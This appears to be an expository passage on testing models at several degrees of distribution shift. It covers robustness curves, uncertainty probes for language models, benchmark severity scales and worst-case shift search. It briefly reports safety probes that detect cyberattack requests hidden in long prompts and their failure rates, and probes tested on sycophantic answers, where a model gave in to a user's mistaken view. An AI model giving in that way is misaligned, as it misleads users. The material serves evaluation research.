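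The areas under the curves are more informative. Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each network's robust-accuracy curve by that of an imaginary network that withstands, on every image, as much as the best of the tested networks does. If one network leads at the usual threshold but has a smaller area, the two curves must cross somewhere. This happens for several pairs (the study labels its networks C1 to C20 and I1 to I10):

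| Norm and usual threshold | Networks | Robust accuracy at the threshold (%) | Area score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | C19 and C9 | 70.3 and 58.9 | 59.5 and 60.4 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | C4 and C6 | 67.9 and 66.7 | 83.8 and 87.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | I3 and I4 | 54.1 and 51.3 | 75.0 and 79.5 |

In the first pair, C19 leads C9 by 11 points at a perturbation size of 0.5, far more than chance could explain with 1,000 images, but C9 does enough better at larger perturbations to have a slightly larger area. I3 has the highest accuracy of all ten ImageNet networks at 4/255 but only the fourth-largest area.

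Scionis and colleagues say they observed just one ℓ∞ pair, I1 and I3, whose order reverses above the usual threshold. The areas they report suggest there are more. C6 has a larger area than C4, but RobustBench lists what appear to be the same two models, and there C6 is less accurate both on clean images (88.7% against 92.2%) and at 8/255 (66.1% against 67.7%), measured on the full test set. C6's larger area therefore almost certainly comes from thresholds above 8/255.

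The area score also weights severity. The area under a robust-accuracy curve equals the average size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image, so an image that withstands a very large perturbation can make up for several that fail at small ones. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their application. The choice makes no difference for some pairs of networks. For example, C9 is less robust than C6 at every size under the ℓ∞ norm, so a test at any informative threshold would have ranked them correctly.

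## Uncertainty probes for language models, from near to distant test data

A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so developers want a warning when an answer is unreliable. An uncertainty probe can provide this warning. It is a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct, using the model's internal activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, but training one requires answers marked as right or wrong. Users will ask questions unlike those used to train the probe, and a probe that fails on such questions may let wrong answers through without a warning.

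Papers disagree about how well uncertainty probes handle unfamiliar data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) suggest that part of the disagreement comes from testing at different strengths of shift. They built a framework called ProbeDrift, with five settings meant to run from near to distant test data, and trained more than 2,000 probes.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

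ProbeDrift scores a probe by how well it sorts answers. It rejects the answers the probe is least sure of, one after another, and tracks the average correctness of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) gives the prediction-rejection ratio:

PRR = (AUC_probe − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random)

A PRR of 1 matches an oracle that always rejects the worst remaining answer, 0 matches rejecting answers at random, and a negative value is worse than random.

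Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers. The oracle rejects the wrong answers first, so after it rejects none, one, two and three answers, the share of right answers among the rest is 50%, 67%, 100% and 100%. A probe that rejects a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gets 50%, 67%, 50% and 100%. Random rejection stays at 50% on average. Summed over the four steps, the oracle beats random rejection by 117 points and the probe beats it by 67, so the probe's PRR is 67/117, or 0.57.

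As with the F1 score, averaging the PRRs of several test sets doesn't give the PRR of their mixture, which has to be computed by ranking all the answers together.

### Five training sets for the same questions

In the image experiments, the model usually stayed the same while the test data changed. ProbeDrift keeps the test questions and changes the probe's training data, always using 1,800 training examples. For a question-answering test set, the settings are:

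| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | The test set's own training examples |
| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, six of questions and three of summaries |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD, a collection of medical questions |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, different task | SamSum, a collection of summarised chats |

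The questions are the same in every setting, so a lower score in a later setting can't come from harder questions. But each score comes from a newly trained probe, so the performance curve describes a training method rather than a single finished model.

### Results on short answers

The next table gives the PRR for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, averaged over three datasets with answers of about two words. SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes one layer's activations as input. Uhead uses the model's attention patterns and word probabilities. SATMD measures how far the activations lie from those of the training examples. Maximum sequence probability, which needs no training, is the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer. HUQ-SATMD combines the two. The last row averages all 11 trained methods in the study, including six not shown in the table.

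| Method | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
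| Maximum sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Average of 11 trained methods | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

In the leave-one-out setting, HUQ-SATMD beats SAPLMA on the middle layer by 0.13. In the next setting, HUQ-SATMD drops to −0.14, while SAPLMA still scores 0.26. The ranking also reverses on Google's Gemma-2-9B, where HUQ-SATMD scores 0.59 to SAPLMA's 0.35 in the first setting and 0.00 to SAPLMA's 0.11 in the second. Someone who benchmarked the two methods only with leave-one-out training would choose HUQ-SATMD, which does no better than chance in the next setting.

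HUQ-SATMD's 0.59 is also the only out-of-distribution score on short answers, for either model, that beats maximum sequence probability, and the margin is only 0.02. Someone who can't predict what users will ask would do better with maximum sequence probability, which needs no training. Its score is as constant as the causal coefficient's error in the regression example, but here that is because the method has no training data to change. The row therefore doesn't show that maximum sequence probability would hold up if the questions changed. On three datasets with longer answers, it scores −0.01.

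The trained probes do poorly on long answers too. SAPLMA on the middle layer scores 0.32 in-distribution and between 0.03 and 0.12 elsewhere. Part of this drop comes from the study's default grader, AlignScore, a model that estimates whether an answer agrees with the reference. When GPT-5 graded both the training and the test answers for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, SAPLMA scored 0.69 in-distribution, 0.31 after leave-one-out training and 0.46 after training on several summarisation datasets.

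### Differences that near tests miss

Some design choices make little difference until the training data are very unlike the test data. A probe can read the activations at the last token of an answer, or average them over the whole answer. Across six language models, Stacey and colleagues found that averaging scored 0.59 in-distribution and the last token scored 0.57. After leave-one-out training, both scored 0.27. After training on a different task, averaging scored 0.20 and the last token 0.08. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have seen little reason to prefer averaging.

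According to Stacey and colleagues, the papers that introduced the tested methods tended to use near settings, where robustness is easier to achieve. For example, the paper that introduced HUQ-SATMD tested it only with leave-one-out training, the one out-of-distribution setting where it does well.

Their wider survey of the literature is more mixed. It lists 13 earlier papers with out-of-distribution tests, and eight of them did test probes on a different task. Seven of the 13 report that their method beat every baseline out of distribution, and four of those seven had tested on a different task, compared with four of the other six. So the survey gives little support to the idea that favourable conclusions come mainly from near tests. (The text also says that 54% of the papers tested only one type of shift, but the survey's own table shows six of 13, or 46%.)

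Papers still draw broad conclusions from tests on data close to the training data. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) trains probes to recognise ambiguous medical questions and tests them on another set of medical questions. It concludes from the good results that language models represent this kind of uncertainty in largely the same way whatever the dataset, but the test can't show whether that holds outside medicine.

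### Why the probes fail

To find out what goes wrong, Stacey and colleagues reduced the activations to the two dimensions that best predicted correctness in the training data. Right and wrong answers partly separated along these dimensions with in-distribution training, overlapped more with leave-one-out training, and were largely mixed with training on a different task.

A simple linear probe still works when its training and test examples come from the same dataset, so the activations must still contain information about correctness. The researchers conclude that the relation between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. Similarly, when the pre-trained image networks were tested under mild noise, the classifier failed although the features still contained the information needed to classify the images.

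Sometimes most of the decline happens in one step. On SciQ's science questions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual correctness falls from 0.52 in-distribution to 0.46 with leave-one-out training, and then to 0.25. On TriviaQA, it falls from 0.54 to 0.26 and then barely changes, at 0.27.

### Are the five settings in order?

Scores often rise in settings that are supposed to be more distant. On Llama, seven of the 11 trained methods score higher after training on several summarisation datasets than after training on MedQUAD, which shares the task of the test set. On Gemma, the averages over the 11 methods are 0.13 for MedQUAD, 0.05 for several summarisation datasets and 0.23 for SamSum alone. The setting with the lowest average differs between the two language models, and in neither case is it the one labelled most distant.

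Chance explains some of this, because each main result comes from a single training run. When SAPLMA on the last layer was tested on SciQ after different-task training, that single run scored −0.33, while five runs averaged −0.02. Using the average would raise the method's score in the table from −0.14 to about −0.04. Chance is less likely to explain why the average over 11 methods is higher for SamSum than for MedQUAD on both language models.

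The separate test sets suggest another cause. These are the scores of SAPLMA on the middle layer of Llama:

| Test set | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| SciQ | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| CoQA | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

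Only TriviaQA follows the intended order. For CoQA, MedQUAD is by far the worst training set. CoQA asks questions about a passage given to the model, and summarisation also depends on a given text, so it may well be closer to CoQA than medical questions are, even though the task has a different name.

The number of training datasets also changes between settings, from nine to one to three and back to one. A varied training set can help by itself. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe for true statements transferred better after training on word definitions, which cover many topics, than after training on the locations of cities. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of shift mix several factors, including variety, answer length, subject and difficulty.

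The choice of grader can also change how training setups rank. On PubMedQA, with AlignScore as the grader at test time, SAPLMA gets its highest out-of-distribution score after training on several summarisation datasets (0.19) and its lowest after leave-one-out training (0.04). With GPT-5 as the grader, training on the summarisation datasets gives the lowest score (0.06), and leave-one-out training gives 0.32.

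The five settings are therefore ordered by design rather than by measured distance. The order doesn't affect the crossover between HUQ-SATMD and SAPLMA or any method's worst score, but it does affect claims that probes decline steadily with distance or fail at a certain point. ProbeDrift supports only a coarse order, in which probes usually do best on their own dataset, less well after training on a mixture that includes similar datasets, and worse still in the other three settings.

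Averaging over more pairs of datasets makes the ranking of methods more dependable. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained uncertainty probes on seven datasets in three groups: short questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. With ten training-and-test pairs within groups and 32 across them, no single dataset has as much influence on the results as MedQUAD has in ProbeDrift. On average, performance dropped when the dataset changed and dropped further when the group changed too. Probes that used raw activations were among the best in-distribution but lost much of their advantage under shift, while some that used summary statistics kept more of their performance. On long texts about people, books and cities, the ranking varied with the language model and the subject.

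### Measuring the distance between datasets

A single scale may not fit natural datasets at all. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested every probe on every dataset. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well to one another. These probes scored only about 0.55 on answers in which the model had given in to a user's mistaken opinion. Probes trained on a dataset in which the model was asked to play a dishonest person scored about 0.28 on the other kinds of truth, well below chance.

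The gap between two datasets also depended on the language model. Probes trained on factual and similar statements reached 0.74 on the flattering answers in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. A scale of shift degrees that fits one version of a model may therefore not fit another version.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, offer a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly. It compares the weights u of a transferred probe with the weights v of a reference probe trained on the new data:

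similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Σ is the covariance of the activations on the new data, so directions in which those activations hardly vary contribute little to the similarity. Across three language models and 24 datasets, this similarity explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every condition. Ordinary cosine similarity, which weights all directions equally, explained as little as 6%.

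The researchers also prove why the relation is nearly a straight line. Let s be the difference between the transferred probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If both classes are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, then AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a good probe could also separate the new data very well, the similarity is close to s/√(4 + s²). For s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is about 0.45. For s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting AUROC against similarity gives almost a straight line.

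But this means that the similarity mostly restates the probe's performance. Computing it also requires labelled examples from the new data, which a developer could use to test the probe directly. The similarity depends on both the probe and the dataset, so two probes trained on the same data can have different distances to the same target. Nobody can use it to rank test sets by distance before testing a probe on them.

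Stacey and colleagues' Hybrid Back-Off measures how far each answer's activations lie from the training data, which requires no labels. As this distance grows, the method relies less on the probe and more on maximum sequence probability. On Llama's short answers it scores 0.66 in-distribution, 0.61 after leave-one-out training and 0.57 in the other three settings, where maximum sequence probability alone also scores 0.57. The method ignores the probe for any answer that lies further out than about half of the training examples, so nearly every answer in those three settings probably passed that threshold. This protects users from a failing probe on short answers, but not on long ones, where maximum sequence probability also fails.

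### Language shifts with a graded strength

Some changes to text do come in degrees. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements at increasing intensity, changed their word order or translated them. It measured the shift by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Unlike ProbeDrift, it retrained its probes on the altered statements, so it tests whether true and false statements are still separable at all.

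For typos, punctuation and word order, the probes got worse roughly as perplexity rose. Translation into French or Spanish hurt them more but hardly raised perplexity, so even a measured distance can misjudge the size of a different kind of shift. The study also included an untrained method, which prompts the language model to judge whether a statement is true and uses the probability of "true" as the score. On simple factual statements, this method declined faster than the trained probes, so untrained methods may not perform consistently when the questions themselves change.

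How steep a decline looks can depend on the measure of success. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained mostly small language models to transform strings of letters step by step, for example by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They tested familiar sequences of operations, new combinations of familiar operations, combinations with an unfamiliar operation, and entirely unfamiliar ones:

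| Operations in the test | Fully correct outputs (%) | Edit distance from the correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sequences | 100 | 0 |
| New combinations | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Partly unfamiliar | 0 | 0.17 |
| Entirely unfamiliar | 0 | 0.30 |

If only fully correct outputs count, the models fail at the first step of the shift, and later steps look equally bad. However, the edit distance, which reflects how many changes would correct the output, keeps growing. String length is a simpler way to measure the shift. Models trained on four-letter strings already failed to give fully correct outputs for strings of three or five letters.

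Shift can also be measured by context length, the amount of text a model has to read. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them on short prompts only, then tested them on attack requests hidden in very long prompts full of code. On attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a probe that takes a weighted average over the whole prompt missed 10.0%, and a probe designed by an automated search missed 9.7%. On the long prompts, the averaging probe missed 87.9% and the probe designed by search missed 4.8%.

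The averaging probe probably fails because a short request hardly affects an average over so much text. Training it on long prompts as well reduced its misses to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute. The automatically designed probe raised more false alarms on harmless long prompts, 1.7% compared with none. Those prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the study tested no lengths between them and the short prompts, so the averaging probe could start failing at almost any length in that range.

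## When one degree is enough, and how to choose and report several

Testing at several degrees of shift takes extra work, and it can't change a ranking if the models keep the same order at every degree. There is good evidence that they often do, at least roughly.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared in-distribution accuracy with accuracy under shift for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They put both accuracies on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This scale stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the models then lay close to a rising straight line. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

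| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original data collection | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also a repeat | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog from CIFAR-10-C | 0.990 |
| Satellite photos up to 2013 | Photos from 2016 to 2018, worst-scoring region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness from CIFAR-10-C | 0.940 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pre-trained models | 0.881 |
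| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On several of these shifts, training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line rather than off it.

Suppose that a line like this exists at every degree d of some shift, so that each model f satisfies

Φ⁻¹(A_f(d)) = a(d) + b(d) · Φ⁻¹(A_f(0))

with the same a(d) and b(d) for all models. As long as b(d) is positive, the best model on clean data is also the best at every other degree, and no two performance curves cross. A benchmark could then use any single degree, and someone who wanted only a ranking wouldn't need shifted data at all.

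Miller and colleagues derive such a line for a simple case. Two equally common classes have normally distributed inputs with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖)). The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves μ by a distance β in a random direction Δ. On the probit scale, the new accuracy is

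(α/γ) · (old accuracy) + β · θᵀΔ/(γσ‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 90% falls to 81.5%, so their ranking stays the same.

### Where the line breaks down

A close linear fit across thousands of very different models doesn't determine how two similar models rank. If the shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical deviation of 0.05 from the line, or about 0.9 percentage points for a model with 90% accuracy. Many methods compared on benchmarks differ by no more than that.

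Different groups of models can also follow different lines. On the wildlife photos, Miller and colleagues found one line for models pre-trained on ImageNet and another for models trained from scratch. So a model from one group can do worse in-distribution than a model from the other but better under shift.

Their theory also suggests why noise is an exception. Suppose model F relies on a faint but precise feature, with means of +0.2 and −0.2 in the two classes and a standard deviation of 0.1. Model G relies on a strong but variable feature, with means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. F has an accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%, and G has Φ(1), or 84.1%. If noise with standard deviation s is added to both features, the accuracies become Φ(0.2/√(0.01 + s²)) and Φ(1/√(1 + s²)). They are equal at s ≈ 0.18, and at s = 0.5 F has 65% and G has 81%. Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation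 for the noisy digits, in which some networks relied on small details and others on the overall shape.

If the noise instead multiplied both variances by the same factor, it would shrink both probit accuracies in proportion and F would stay ahead. When Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The tumour slides in WILDS are a worse exception. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same dataset in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). For nearly every network, the versions with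 higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital.

The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, and some were visible only in enlarged plots. The pattern became much clearer when the researchers trained 24,000 more classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, then fell as in-distribution accuracy kept rising. The researchers also found inverse patterns, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets, where they did not use this training method.

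Earlier studies may have missed such patterns because of the models they included. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten epochs and pooled all ten networks, the inverse pattern disappeared from the plot. Selecting models for high in-distribution accuracy causes the same problem, because it discards the models that would reveal a trade-off.

If the shift comes in degrees, an inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy implies crossovers between models as the shift grows. Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, most features that work in training still work, so both accuracies rise together. As the shift grows, more of these features become misleading, and the relation can weaken or reverse. They call this ordering informal and say it is hard to estimate how often inverse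 patterns occur. Their evidence shows that in-distribution accuracy can mislead, but not that it usually does.

### Varying the amount of shift in training

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. They kept the test distribution fixed and varied the training data. In one experiment, an irrelevant attribute such as colour correlated with the correct label in most training images, and they increased the shift by reducing the number of exceptions. In another, some values of the attribute were rare in training, and they varied how rare.

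Some of the results support testing at one degree. Under the misleading correlation, the best method on average was consistently CycleGAN, which learns to change the attribute's value in an image. When some values were rare, pre-training on ImageNet was consistently best. But these are averages over datasets, so changes in the methods' ranking on individual datasets could have cancelled out.

The results depended on both the kind of shift and the dataset. Pre-training was best on the synthetic datasets when some attribute values were missing from training, but not on tumour slides or wildlife photos. On a dataset of simple shapes, swapping the roles of colour and shape made every method generalise perfectly. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone. Someone with a limited budget might therefore learn more by testing a second kind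 of shift than by adding a tenth degree of the first.

### What one degree can settle

One degree is enough to rank f and g over a range of shifts if A_f(d) − A_g(d) keeps the same sign throughout that range, meaning the curves don't cross there. Crossings outside the range don't matter to the user.

A pilot test at both ends and the middle of the range gives some idea of whether this condition holds. If one model leads clearly at all three degrees, the lead would have to reverse twice for the curves to cross in between, which is possible but less likely. If the lead shrinks steadily towards one end, the curves may be about to cross. One degree is also enough if users will meet only one, as with a factory camera under constant lighting.

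A test at one degree can rank models correctly without showing how much they differ at other degrees, as with TENT's gain on CIFAR-10-C. It can also give a model's worst-case performance if it uses the strongest degree in the range and accuracy never rises as the shift grows, but it can't identify the degree at which the model starts to fail.

### Defining the scale

A benchmark with several degrees needs a scale, and a physical unit such as millimetres of rain per hour is ideal because users can measure it themselves. Where there is no such unit, designers often use program settings or a measure of image similarity. The severity calibration in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* shows how little a level number can mean across corruptions. It uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls by 10 decibels whenever the mean squared pixel difference grows tenfold, and structural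 similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. These are averages over 500 ImageNet photos:

| Corruption and level | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, level 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian noise, level 1 | 24.5 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise, level 4 | 15.8 | 0.24 |
| Fog, level 1 | 14.4 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise, level 5 | 13.4 | 0.17 |
| Patch masking, level 5 | 11.8 | 0.67 |

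By both PSNR and SSIM, the strongest JPEG compression changes a photo less than the weakest noise does. The ranking can also depend on the measure. The mildest fog changes a photo more than level 4 noise does according to PSNR, but much less according to SSIM.

Neither measure reliably predicts how hard a corruption is for a model. By PSNR, patch masking (covering part of the photo) at level 5 changes the image more than noise at level 5, but the three tested models scored 47% to 54% under the masking and 5% to 9% under the noise. Each corruption therefore needs its own curve, and "level 3" shouldn't be treated as the same amount of shift across corruptions.

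The same level can also differ in strength between datasets. Fog at level 1 has a PSNR of 14.4 on ImageNet but 26.2 on CIFAR-10. Levels 3 and 4 of motion blur on CIFAR-10 have identical averages on both measures, so a model's curve could be flat there simply because the blur hardly increased.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses a human-centred scale, with a reference range followed by near-OOD and far-OOD ranges. None of its contrast settings fell into the reference range, so even the mildest one was a shift by this standard, which would have been hard to notice from the settings alone.

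### Setting the end points

Each image's original label must still be correct at the strongest shift level, because differences between models on unrecognisable images are mostly noise. People can check this using a sample from that level alone. If 300 randomly chosen images all still show their labelled object, the designers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the images at that level no longer do.

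Low human accuracy isn't enough reason to drop a level, because some images may remain clear. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* reports that people still agreed strongly about some low-contrast images at a high level of distortion. Designers can remove only the unclear images, but they then have to remove the same images from every level. Otherwise the curve would compare different sets of images, and the strongest level could look easier than the one below it.

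The range of shift degrees should match the conditions expected in use. Weather records show how much snow a region gets, and old camera images show how dark the scenes become. It makes sense to also test slightly beyond the expected maximum, because an unusually bad winter could exceed it and the model's accuracy could collapse there. These extra levels can appear on the curve without counting towards an average.

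### Placing the levels

Evenly spaced levels waste tests where accuracy barely changes. A designer can start with a few widely spaced levels and add more where accuracy drops most. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, the first tests are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and most of the drop lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Testing the midpoint shows which half contains the steeper fall. After three such steps, the interval is about 0.03 wide.

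Models can break at different degrees, so every model needs testing at every added level. If the designer adds levels only around one model's breaking point, an unweighted average will count that region too heavily and put that model at a disadvantage. Repeated halving also assumes one main drop, so it could miss a dip at a mild level like the one VLM-RobustBench found for glass blur. A few levels should therefore stay spread over the rest of the range.

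### Comparing models on the same items

If two models see the same images, the images they both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between them. Let p be the share that only f gets right and q the share that only g gets right. The difference in accuracy is p − q, with a standard error of

√((p + q − (p − q)²)/n)

for n independent images. Suppose f scores 70% and g scores 67% on 1,000 images, with p = 8% and q = 5%. The standard error of the three-point difference is 1.1 points. With separate sets of 1,000 images for each model, it would be 2.1 points, and the same difference could easily be chance.

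To claim a crossover, researchers need two such comparisons, one at a degree where f is clearly ahead and another at a degree where g is. A clear lead that shrinks to nothing isn't enough. When every degree uses the same photos, the results at different degrees aren't independent. To put an interval around an average over degrees, researchers should therefore resample whole photos with all their versions, instead of treating each version as a new photo.

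These intervals apply to two finished models. A claim about training methods also needs several training runs of each method, because different random seeds can change the results by more than the choice of images does.

### Stating the weights

Once a benchmark has results at several levels, someone will want a single number. Models A and B, the invented pair from the ImageNet-C section, show how much that number can depend on the weights:

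| Expected use | Weights for levels 1 to 5 | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mild | 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 78.75 | 67.60 |
| All levels equally common | 0.20 each | 64.00 | 64.00 |
| Mostly severe | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 | 47.25 | 60.40 |

A's lead of about 11 points becomes a deficit of about 13 when the weights are reversed. A user who is unsure which weights to use may need only a rough estimate of how often each pattern applies. A is better overall if the mostly severe pattern applies in less than about 46% of cases and the mostly mild one applies in the rest.

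A model that leads at every level has the higher average under any weights, so the weights can change the order of two models only if their curves cross. That is also when one degree isn't enough to rank them. Publishing the score at each level alongside the average lets readers apply their own weights.

Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, tested the effect of changing the severity distribution. They rendered 10,000 scenes of simple objects with eight corruptions and tested six methods that divide a scene into objects without labelled examples. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true objects, from 0 to 100. In one version of the benchmark, they drew each corruption's strength evenly from a range. In the other, they drew it from a half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve, so that mild values were the most common and extreme ones were rare.

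Under lens distortion, GENESISv2 scored higher than SPACE with the half-normal distribution (18.6 to 17.3) but lower with the even distribution (26.3 to 28.4). The confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. Clouds produced a similar reversal between GENESISv2 and another method, IODINE, though the intervals for the even distribution barely overlap.

For lens distortion, all six methods scored lower with the half-normal distribution than with the even range, even though the half-normal was meant to emphasize mild cases. Drenkow and Unberath attribute this to its long tail. The width of the distribution must matter too. If the even range goes from 0 to 1, its mean is 0.5, but a half-normal distribution built from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 has a mean of about 0.8. A benchmark's documentation therefore has to include the parameters of the severity distribution as well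 as the distribution's name.

The reversal is well supported for the two trained models but not for the methods behind them. For each method, Drenkow and Unberath used the best of three training runs, and their intervals account only for variation from the choice of scenes. SPACE scored 51 on clean scenes in these tests, but 12 in a later experiment that also trained it on clean scenes.

### Searching for the worst shift

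Curves become impractical when many things can change at once. For example, 31 adjustable quantities with three levels each give more than 600 trillion combinations. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a way to search for the worst combination using only data from the training distribution.

Their running example is a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. The developer worries that testing policy will change, and describes the change with a parameter δ added to the log-odds of a test. In their simulation, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. At δ = 2 these rates rise to 73% and 95%, and at δ = −2 they fall to 5% and 27%. Limiting δ to between −2 and 2 defines a range of policies, which the researchers call a robustness set. With separate parameters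 for healthy and sick patients and no limits, the worst case would be a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is unrealistic.

To find the worst shift within the limits, they approximate the average loss by a quadratic formula:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

Here ℓ is the model's loss on one case, E[ℓ] is its average on the original data, and the vector g and matrix H describe how the average starts to change as δ moves away from zero. We can estimate g and H from the original data. If δ is a single number that changes all testing rates, g is the average covariance between the loss and whether a test was ordered, among patients of the same age and health. If the model does worse on untested patients than on otherwise similar tested ones, g is negative and a cut in testing raises the loss. Fast algorithms can find the largest value of such a formula over all δ up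 to a given length, even when δ has many parameters.

The approximation is good only for small shifts. Suppose doctors test half of all patients, and the model's average loss is 0.2 on tested patients and 0.5 on untested ones. Here H is zero, so the formula gives 0.35 − 0.075δ. At δ = −1 it gives 0.425, close to the true 0.419. At δ = −2 it gives 0.50 instead of 0.464, and at δ = −4 it gives 0.65, which is higher than the average loss on either group. For linear models with normally distributed variables, however, like the anchor regression example, the formula is exact for shifts of any size.

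Thams and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated portraits. They allowed 31 changes in how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick occur together, with a total length of at most 2. The shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. They compared one typical shift with 400 random shifts of the same length, all of which lowered accuracy less. When they raised the limit to 8, the average drop grew from 3.8 to 23 percentage points, so a worst-case result depends on the stated limit as much as an average depends on its weights.

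They warn that a worst-case loss may be too optimistic if the set leaves out important real-world changes. The method works by reweighting existing cases, and it needs records of the attributes that change. It can estimate the effect of more bald women in the portraits, but not of a new camera that blurs every portrait. Tests that alter images by graded amounts complement it because they can include conditions that never occurred in training.

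### Cost and unrealistic extremes

A benchmark can add shift levels without increasing the total number of test images. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error is 0.2 points with 50,000 images and 0.65 points with 5,000. Ten levels with 5,000 images each take as much computing time as one level with 50,000, and for most purposes the accuracy curve is worth the loss of precision at each level.

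The objection is stronger when each level requires new field data, expert labels or retraining. A developer who can test only one level should choose the degree of shift most common in the expected use and report it. If a second level is possible, it should probably be the strong end of the expected range. Testing there gives the worst-case performance if accuracy falls steadily, and it may also reveal a crossover.

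Another objection is that extreme levels reward models for handling images that nobody will take. This is a good reason to exclude such levels from an average, and sometimes from the benchmark. But it doesn't justify using a single moderate level, since realistic conditions usually span more than one degree.

### Natural data without a scale

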